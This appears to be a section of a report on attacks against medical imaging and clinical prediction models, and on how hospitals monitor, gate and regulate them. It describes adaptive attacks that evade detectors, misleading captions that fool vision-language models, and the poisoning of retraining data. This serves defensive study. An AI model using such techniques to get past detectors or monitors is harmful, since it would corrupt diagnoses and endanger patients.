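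The model also has to ignore any detail that an attacker could erase, even if it helps with the diagnosis, so accuracy on unaltered images tends to fall. Hasan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a malaria model whose accuracy falls from 98% to 92%. Suppose this model also classifies 60% of attacked images correctly, while the undefended model gets all of them wrong. The defense then reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than one image in 11. Even at lower attack rates, a hospital might want the defense if errors on attacked images did unusual harm.

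The protection also depends on which changes the developers included in training. Training against tiny changes to every pixel may not protect a model against a rotated image or a patch of strong speckle.

### A guarantee within a fixed distance

Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The software adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of many copies of an image, then reports the model's most common answer. If a perturbation is small compared with $\sigma$, noisy copies of the altered image look much like noisy copies of the original, so the share of copies that receive each answer cannot change much.

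Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation shorter than the certified radius $R$ can change the reported answer:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, it turns 0.95 into 1.645 and 0.05 into −1.645. With $\sigma=0.25$ and those two probabilities, the radius is 0.125 × 3.29, or about 0.41.

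The radius limits the length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it can't be compared directly with the pixel changes of 0.004 in the attacks described earlier. Changing every pixel of a single-channel 224 by 224 image by 0.004 gives a length of 0.004 × 224, or about 0.90, which is outside the guarantee. An attack of that size might still fail, but it isn't guaranteed to. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the guarantee covers only changes up to 0.0018, less than half a brightness level, but it would cover a change of 0.04 to each of 100 pixels if the rest stayed the same.

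More noise would increase the radius, but noise of 0.25 is already a quarter of the range from black to white and could hide a small nodule. Alternatively, the model could reach a radius of 0.90 with the same noise if it gave the same answer on about 99.98% of noisy copies. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 18,000 copies, all with the same answer. Hasan and colleagues calculate that 100 copies would take their malaria model about 10 seconds per image instead of 0.1. At that speed, 18,000 copies would take half an hour.

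The guarantee also says nothing about whether the answer is correct. If the model misdiagnoses the original image, smoothing can certify the wrong diagnosis.

### Testing defenses against an attacker who knows them

Other defenses leave the diagnostic model alone and check or clean its inputs. Their developers often test them with images designed to fool an undefended model, but a real attacker may know about the defense and design the attack to get past it. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, rebuilt five published defenses and attacked them in this way, with perturbations no larger than those in the original tests. The table shows the accuracy of the defended models in percent:

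| Defense | Images | No attack | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual internal activity | Chest X-rays | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4.0 |
| Several models voting | Lung CT | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Built-in denoiser | Chest X-rays | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3.0 |
| Extra layers meant to resist perturbations | Chest X-rays | 84.6 | 50.0 | 22.9 |
| Adversarial training plus a detector | Chest X-rays | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
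| Adversarial training plus a detector | Retinal scans | 99.0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

The detector in the first row uses the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, $z$. It learns their average, $\mu$, and their spread on clean images, and flags an image whose numbers are too unusual. Levy and colleagues gave their attack a second aim, to keep $z$ close to $\mu$. In simplified form, the attacker solves

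$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\lVert z(x+\delta)-\mu\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The detector's AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones fell from 0.97 to 0, which means that every attacked image looked more normal to it than every clean one. A hospital could start flagging images that look too normal, but the attacker could adapt to that as well.

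The voting models were no harder to fool. The researchers calculated a one-step perturbation for each model and applied the average, which reduced accuracy to zero even though the developers' method includes attacked images in the training data.

The researchers used a different standard network for two of the defenses, the voting models and the extra layers, because the published design performed poorly on their data, so those results may not apply exactly to the original versions. Still, all five defenses failed, and Levy and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defense try to break it and publish the result.

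### Cleaning images before diagnosis

Dietrich and McShannon tried three ways to repair the thyroid images they had attacked. The simplest blurred the image slightly and replaced each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. The second averaged the model's outputs over five randomly resized and blurred copies. The third also shifted the copies, added noise and varied their brightness, then gave more weight to pixels on which the copies agreed.

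After the speckle attack, blurring raised the average Dice coefficient from 0.47 to 0.57, and the other two methods raised it to 0.55. The three methods recovered 28% to 36% of the drop caused by the attack. On unattacked images, no method lowered the average by more than about 0.003. Against the texture attack, the gains were 0.01 to 0.02, and the study was too small to distinguish these from chance.

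Some of the apparent repair may occur only because blurring makes the model draw larger outlines. On unattacked images, blurring raised the share of the nodule that the model found from 76% to 81%, but lowered the share of the outlined area that was nodule from 81% to 76%. It had a similar effect after the texture attack.

The researchers made the attacked images using the undefended model. Dietrich and McShannon consider this realistic because a hospital might add a defense without the attacker's knowledge. However, an attacker who ran the same trial-and-error search on the defended system would select changes that survive the blurring, even without knowing the system used blurring.

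Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, tested two other repairs on models trained by federated learning, in which hospitals build a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of patient records. The researchers simulated five hospitals and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The first repair, a counterattack, adds a small perturbation of its own to move the image's internal representation away from where the attacker put it. The other, CLIPure, adjusts the representation directly to resemble that of a clean image. The table shows accuracy in percent under PGD, for a model that simply averages the hospitals' updates:

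| Images | Attack | No defense | Counterattack | CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs on CT | Weak | 77 | 21 | 74 |
| Organs on CT | Strong | 49 | 16 | 53 |
| Colon tissue | Weak | 38 | 31 | 39 |
| Colon tissue | Strong | 12 | 23 | 19 |
| Kidney cells | Weak | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Kidney cells | Strong | 0 | 32 | 0 |

These figures give little support for Fime and colleagues' conclusion that both defenses reduce the damage and that CLIPure does so more consistently. On the organ scans, the counterattack lowered accuracy under the weak attack from 77% to 21%, while the attack's reported success rate stayed at about 14%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the defense itself. Judging by these figures, the counterattack would lower accuracy on unattacked scans from 90% to about 24%.

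On the kidney cells, accuracy with the counterattack was 32.07% for all four kinds of attack at every strength. The model was probably giving almost every image the same label, which would make it hard to attack but useless for diagnosis. CLIPure changed accuracy by at most 7 points in the table and made the model take 1.8 times as long to run.

### Compressed models and hidden gradients

A model can also look robust because the test attack was too weak. Hasan and colleagues studied models that detect malaria parasites in microscope images and are small enough for portable devices. They compressed one, Swin-Tiny, from 110 to 28 megabytes by storing many of its parameters as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and its accuracy stayed at about 98%. They thought that rounding might also hinder attacks, because a small change to the input often leaves a rounded number the same, leaving the attacker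 no useful gradient to follow.

A one-step attack seemed to confirm this, since the compressed model kept 68% accuracy and the uncompressed one only 15%. But when the researchers used PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.03, the compressed model's accuracy fell to 0%. They attribute the earlier result to gradient masking, which hides the direction of a successful attack without making the model less vulnerable.

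That explanation is uncertain because the paper's procedure calculates the attacks on the uncompressed model, which has no such rounding. The one-step attack may have transferred poorly to a slightly different model. In either case, the PGD result shows that compression did not protect the model.

The attack did less damage when the researchers calculated it on a different kind of network, MobileNetV3. The compressed Swin-Tiny then kept 81% accuracy and the uncompressed one 82%, even with a perturbation budget of 0.1. But an attacker who learned the target's design could build a closer substitute. Levy and colleagues did this against the built-in denoiser by training their own models with the same design, without using the target's parameters, and lowered the target's accuracy to 3%.

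### Training against misleading text

Developers can apply the idea of adversarial training to misleading text as well as to calculated perturbations. Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Aloe-Vision*, took two medical vision-language models and trained them further on 17,200 examples made from bone X-rays. The examples contained false captions printed on the image, false captions in the prompt, wrong legends, or suggestions of a wrong answer. The researchers then tested the same four tricks on eight other datasets, which included X-rays, MRI and ultrasound. The table shows the larger model's accuracy in percent before and after this training, for naming a finding and for locating it:

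| Misleading text | Naming: before | Naming: after | Locating: before | Locating: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 82.0 |
| Caption on the image | 3.5 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 31.0 |
| Caption in the prompt | 8.2 | 51.0 | 2.9 | 57.0 |
| Suggested answer | 75.0 | 63.5 | 19.7 | 54.3 |
| Wrong legend | – | – | 9.4 | 33.1 |

Much of the protection carried over from bone X-rays to other images, and accuracy on ordinary medical tests hardly changed. But captions printed on the image still misled the model, and its accuracy in naming findings was 16%, compared with 42% for random guessing.

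Accuracy on prompts that suggested a wrong answer also fell, from 75% to 63.5%. The original 75% was higher than the model's accuracy without any misleading text. The model may have ruled out the suggested answer, which makes a question with two or three options easier.

Guasch-Martí and colleagues used the same kinds of misleading text in training and testing, so their results don't show whether the model would resist a new kind. They also did not test calculated perturbations.

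### Who would attack a clinical model?

All of these attacks were experiments. In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Science* that US health care already gives people reasons to manipulate the data algorithms use. Insurers increasingly screen claims with machine learning, and some doctors and hospitals bill for more expensive services than they provided.

Other adjustments are harder to call fraud. On its website, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably reject that combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. A doctor who follows this advice is still choosing inputs to get a particular output, though without using gradients.

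Finlayson and colleagues expected such behavior to become more sophisticated. If an insurer paid for the removal of a mole only when a model classified its photograph as melanoma, a dishonest clinic might first submit a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer began checking whose mole it was, the clinic might add a perturbation to the right patient's photograph. A drug company could alter scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm finds an improvement. A doctor sure that a patient needed an opioid might add phrases to the record to get past an insurer's risk model.

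In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) called the attacks on images hypothetical, having found no insurers or regulators that used image models for approvals. Finlayson also thought that attacks meant to hurt patients were unlikely, and that adversarial attacks were far from the biggest concern in medical machine learning, naming distribution shift among the problems that came to mind first.

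Skeptics doubt that anyone would choose such a complicated method. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Matthew Lungren of Stanford said there were "a lot of easier ways to defraud the system". The radiologist Anton Becker and the security researcher David Gugelmann make a similar point in AuntMinnie's *AI-cyberterrorism in radiology*. An attacker first has to get into the hospital's systems, and hospitals have exposed millions of patients' records through image archives open to the internet. Someone with that access can steal data without AI, and may also be able to delete scans or lock the archive and demand a ransom.

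The same breaches concern Levy and colleagues because they show that attackers can reach medical images. Levy and colleagues suggest that someone might alter a scan to support an insurance claim, get treatment sooner or demand a ransom. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, the radiology professor Renato Cuocolo describes a future attacker who corrupts a small share of a hospital's data, then sells the hospital a list of the records it can trust. That attacker would need convincing fake data but would not have to fool a diagnostic model.

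The skeptics' argument is strongest when the attacker is an intruder, who has many simpler options. It is weaker when the attacker supplies the data legitimately, such as a clinic that sends photographs to an insurer, because the clinic doesn't need to break in and wants one particular decision. Finlayson suggests that many people who would never submit another patient's image would be comfortable rotating a photograph or choosing the most favorable of several. The 2018 paper *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that research on attacks should start from at least one realistic example of an attacker with a motive. Insurance claims meet that standard better than secret changes to a hospital's scans.

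Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. None of the later medical studies described in this section documents a real attack, and Hasan and colleagues still called the threat theoretical in 2026. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack may go unnoticed. The altered image looks normal, and nobody can compare it with the original unless a protected copy exists. Experts may also disagree about a borderline mole, so a wrong answer from the model would not necessarily arouse suspicion.

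### Signing files and limiting access

Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals put more effort into securing their image networks than into detecting perturbations. One of their proposals is for scanners to sign each image digitally. The scanner calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the entire file, and encrypts it with a private key that only the scanner has. Before a model analyzes the image, software decrypts the signature with a matching public key and compares the result with a new hash of the file. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the two will not match. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has a field for such signatures, and some scanners can create them.

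Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a hash of each image when it is captured. This works only if an attacker who changes the image cannot also replace the hash. A digital signature avoids that problem because forging one requires the private key.

A digital signature reveals a change of any size, while randomized smoothing protects only against changes below a certain limit. To alter a signed image undetected, an intruder would have to steal the key, take control of the scanner before it signs the image, or interfere with the software after the check. Deleting files or locking the archive would remain just as easy, so signatures could make those attacks relatively more attractive. Signatures also take work to maintain, because compressing an image or removing the patient's name changes the file, and any system that does this has to sign the new version with its own key.

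Signatures do not stop someone who controls what the camera or scanner records. A dermatologist can tilt the camera, and Hasan and colleagues mention that someone could place a printed pattern on a blood smear. In both cases the signature would still be valid, because nobody changed the file after it was recorded.

Access controls limit what an attacker can learn as well as what they can change. The thyroid attack used 500 queries per image, so with a limit of 20 queries a day, attacking one image would take 25 days. Keeping a model's parameters secret also helps, although Levy and colleagues warn that an attacker could buy the product and extract the model from it.

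Many hospitals have more basic security problems to fix than adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) cites a finding that imaging systems had the most security issues of any connected medical devices, mainly because of user practice and outdated infrastructure. Becker and Gugelmann write that most healthcare organizations spend less than 6% of their IT budget on security, compared with at least 15% in industries such as banking. Better network security would also protect patients from data theft and ransomware, so it is worth paying for even if nobody ever attacks a diagnostic model.

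## Monitoring and responding to failures in hospitals

Retraining, signal repair and access controls each suit a different cause of failure, but a hospital usually sees a symptom before it knows the cause. Suppose a sepsis model that normally sends about 20 alerts a day sends 45 one day. If alerts were independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so chance would be a poor explanation for the increase. The patients may be sicker, a sensor or data feed may be faulty, or someone may have altered the data.

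### Finding the cause of an alarm

The steps below are reasoning from how the three kinds of failure arise, not a tested protocol, and the numbers are invented.

Staff can first check whether the model has changed by rerunning it on last week's stored inputs. Scores that differ from the original ones would suggest a change in the software. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the deployed version, independent of the vendor's, which would let staff quickly check whether the version had changed.

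If the scores are the same, the next step is to find the input responsible. Staff can take Tuesday's records and replace one input at a time with values typical of the previous week. Suppose the extra alerts disappear when they do this with body temperature. Four kinds of evidence then help to separate the causes:

| Evidence | Changed patients | Faulty sensor or data feed | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
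| Timing | Often builds over days, or follows a known event such as an outbreak | Often starts abruptly, after maintenance, an update or a delivery of equipment | Can start at any time, perhaps after an unusual login |
| Spread | Follows the patients, across devices and related measurements | Follows one device type, laboratory or data connection | May follow certain patients, files or user accounts |
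| File history | Record matches the device | Record matches a faulty device, or software converted the value wrongly | Someone edited the value without a clinical reason, or a signature check fails |
| Repeat measurement | Confirms the value | Another device gives a different value | The patient or the original sample gives a different value from the record |

In this example, 22 of the 25 extra alerts come from three wards that received new ear thermometers on Monday. Nurses take ten patients' temperatures with a new thermometer and an old one, a few minutes apart, and the new ones read 0.8 °C higher on average. The thermometers are the likely cause, so the hospital should replace them and leave the model unchanged.

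If the thermometers agree, and breathing rates and white-cell counts have risen along with temperatures, the patients are probably sicker. If a thermometer's memory shows 37.0 °C but the hospital record shows 38.3 °C, something changed the value between the thermometer and the record. The file history should then show whether software or a user account made the change.

None of this evidence is conclusive alone. An abrupt change can come from a new admissions policy as well as from a broken data feed. A file history that shows no tampering does not rule out an attacker who used a valid account or altered what the sensor recorded in the first place.

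If attacks are rare, an attack may remain unlikely even after staff find a suspicious sign. Suppose tampering causes one in 1,000 rises in sepsis alerts, and staff find an unexplained edit in 80% of those cases but also in 2% of the others. After they find such an edit, the probability of tampering is only about 4%. That is enough to call the security team, but the equipment technicians should keep looking. Meanwhile, nurses should still examine the patients who triggered the alerts, because some may have sepsis whatever caused the rise.

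### Remedies that work against each other

Automatic retraining is risky while the cause of an alarm is unknown, and even recalibration can do harm. Suppose faulty thermometers double every patient's predicted odds of sepsis, and the data team halves the odds to compensate. If the correction stays in place after technicians replace the thermometers, a patient with a true risk of 20% will get a prediction of 11%.

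An attacker could exploit automatic updating by feeding altered records to the system until the model learns from them. Updating after each detected shift, which worked best in the Toronto simulation, seems especially vulnerable because any fault or attack large enough to trigger the detector would also trigger retraining.

Filters can remove evidence of a real change. CHARTwatch clips temperatures at 38.3 °C. If an outbreak raised typical fevers from 38.5 to 40 °C, a shift detector that used the clipped values would receive 38.3 °C both before and after. A quality filter that tends to reject atrial fibrillation as noise would discard part of any real increase in it. A hospital can reduce this risk by also monitoring the raw data and by tracking how much data each filter rejects on each ward and device.

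Freezing all updates until someone has explained the alarm is safer if the data are corrupted, but it prolongs the errors if the patients have changed. A compromise is to let the system retrain but require the new model to pass a set of tests before anyone uses it.

### AEGIS and its rules for updates

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each retrained model on a fixed group of patients that the developers never use for training. The system also checks the latest batch of data for shift and tests the current model on that batch. It then decides whether the new model may go into use and, separately, whether to raise an alarm about the model already in use.

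The researchers tried it on a sepsis model and public intensive care data from two hospitals. They trained an initial model and retrained it ten times, first on real data from one hospital and then on batches designed to provoke each decision. The software applied the rules in this order:

| Decision | Rule in the sepsis test | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 | 10 |
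| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first model's 0.723 | 7 |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 | 6 |
| Approve | No problem found above | 0–5, 8 and 9 |
| Alarm about the current model | Poor performance on the new batch, or a drift score above 0.90 | 8 and 10 |

The drift score appears to be the share of 34 monitored measurements whose distribution has changed significantly. In round 6, when data arrived from the second hospital, the score was 0.412, or 14 of 34.

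In round 10, the researchers added 25,000 records with corrupted measurements and labels, so more than half of the training data were bad. Sensitivity fell from 0.82 to 0.43, and the system rejected the model. AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so a test based on AUROC alone might well have accepted the model.

After a model is rejected, the bad records that produced it remain in the training data. Under the AEGIS design, experts review each batch before it joins the training data, but in the sepsis test the software added every batch regardless. The test ended at round 10, but a hospital in this position would have to remove the corrupted batch before retraining again.

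The rules also sent the new model to clinical review in round 7, when its sensitivity was 0.702, but oddly approved the new model in round 8, when sensitivity was lower, at 0.697. The system raised an alarm about the old model in round 8. Afdideh and colleagues describe the approval and the alarm as independent decisions, but their comparison with simpler versions of the system shows that without the alarm component, the round 8 model would have gone to clinical review too.

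In a separate test with unaltered data, the researchers checked whether the drift score could distinguish patients at the second hospital from those at the first. With 500 patients per batch, the score exceeded 0.30 for every batch from the second hospital and none from the first. With 200 patients, it exceeded 0.30 for 11% of the second hospital's batches, and with 100 for none, even though every batch from the second hospital still scored higher than every batch from the first. A small hospital would need a lower threshold or more time to collect a large enough batch. Finding no false alarms in 100 batches is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

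The second trial used a model that outlines brain tumors on MRI. To be approved, a new model had to do at least as well on the fixed test set as the last approved one. The system approved models with average Dice coefficients of up to 0.742, then rejected the next five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

The rules would have approved all five models if they had tolerated a drop slightly larger than 0.019. No model scored more than 0.02 below the one before, but together the changes would have lowered the score from 0.742 to 0.698. A rule that compares each update only with the previous one can permit a gradual decline, so it also needs a fixed minimum score. AEGIS had a minimum of 0.676, which was too low to stop these models.

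Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative and say that real ones must come from a formal analysis of clinical risk. The drift score cannot detect concept shift. Someone could also poison the data so that it harms one group of patients without changing the averages. The researchers suggest running older, validated versions alongside the current model and investigating when their outputs start to differ, but they have not tested this.

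### Authority to switch a model off

When AEGIS rejects an update and also raises an alarm, the hospital has no acceptable new model and has reason to doubt the old one. Someone then has to decide whether to switch the old model off, and staff need another way to find sick patients.

Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on the safety of medical technology, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has authority over a tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between the authority to override the system immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to declare it safe to restart. Different people can hold these powers. A nurse can disregard one alert, but suspending a model at night requires someone on call who is authorized to do it. The hospital should restart the model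 only when it has evidence that the cause of the failure is gone.

The fallback for a failed model depends on what the model does. For a sepsis model, it could be scheduled checks of vital signs and a score that nurses calculate by hand. If a model decides which scans radiologists read first, the department could return to reading them by order of arrival and the referring doctor's urgency rating. Staff who rarely use the fallback may get slow at it, so it makes sense for them to practice it.

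Hospitals also need to test a model on their own patients before using it, because regulatory clearance is weak evidence of how well it will perform there. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, warns against treating clearance as enough evidence that a model is safe at a particular hospital. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared in the United States by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated only three of the cleared devices on outcomes such as death or readmission.

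After testing a model on past records, a hospital can run it on live data without showing clinicians its outputs, so that its alerts cannot influence what happens to the patients. The hospital can then compare the outputs with the patients' outcomes, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes. This exposes problems with live data, such as Toronto's new troponin scale. A hospital can test an update the same way while the old version is still in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals also remain able to return to an earlier version.

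Requiring a clinician to check every output is a weak safeguard if the checks are cursory. Schabacker gave the example of an X-ray that a clinician only glances at. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* raises the same concern about clinicians who lack time or face too many recommendations. A hospital cannot learn from such checks how often reviewers catch serious errors. It could measure this by adding test cases with known errors to the review queue, provided the test cases cannot enter a patient's record.

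### What hospitals do

Many hospitals appear to skip some of these steps. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their models and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. The rest may have done anything from a single check before launch to continuous monitoring.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments relevant to Britain's National Health Service. Information governance and purchasing were relatively complete at launch, but staff preparation, local testing, and rules for monitoring or stopping the system were less complete. Two deployments are too few to generalize from, and the researchers did not check whether different assessors would have given similar scores.

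*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) discusses a review of 12 deployment studies, none of which reportedly described a formal process for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", but the studies may have left out oversight that existed. Some hospitals do monitor their models, such as the Dutch hospital that used control charts for radiotherapy outlines.

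Responsibility is also often unclear. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for duties, such as monitoring and correction, that nobody has clearly assigned. Lack of money and staff is another obstacle, since a hospital without data scientists cannot easily run the tests described here. The American Hospital Association has asked US regulators to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the lack of resources at rural and safety-net hospitals, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital technology staff.

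### Rules in Europe and Britain

In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation remains the main law for clinical AI sold as a medical device, and it requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Article 15, whose requirements on faults and attacks were described earlier, also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. If these organizations have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

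These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2, 2027, as the start date for AI in devices that need an outside assessment before sale. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2, 2028, at the latest.

The Act also lets manufacturers describe some changes in advance so that those changes do not require a new assessment under the Act. Afdideh and colleagues note that it is still unclear which changes count as substantial, and that the EU has no full equivalent of the American system for approving changes in advance.

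In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require medical device manufacturers to collect safety data on products in use and report serious incidents. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026, but that patients will benefit only if governments enforce and fund the monitoring. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, is also working on common guidance. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers models from design through monitoring to withdrawal.

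### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get future model changes approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews it with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission. Because a model can change under such a plan without a new FDA review, hospitals have another reason to keep their own record of model versions.

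That guidance is final but not legally binding. Broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Final guidance on pulse oximeters is on the second-priority list. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI, which sets no rules, to request comments on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards.

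Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of internet-capable devices with software to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale. In February 2026, the FDA added AAMI CR515, a report on security risks specific to machine learning, to its list of recognized standards. Arnett, writing in 24x7, suggests that hospitals could ask suppliers about the report when they buy equipment.

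The FDA's database of adverse events is poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which found that covariate and concept shift do not count as reportable events. A hospital can report a patient whom a model misdiagnosed, but if the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, there may be no single case that anyone recognizes as the model's fault.

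A new contract may help fill this gap. Schabacker said in November 2026 that the FDA had hired ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part, but Schabacker did not name any or give the contract's value or timetable. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and it has begun to receive them.
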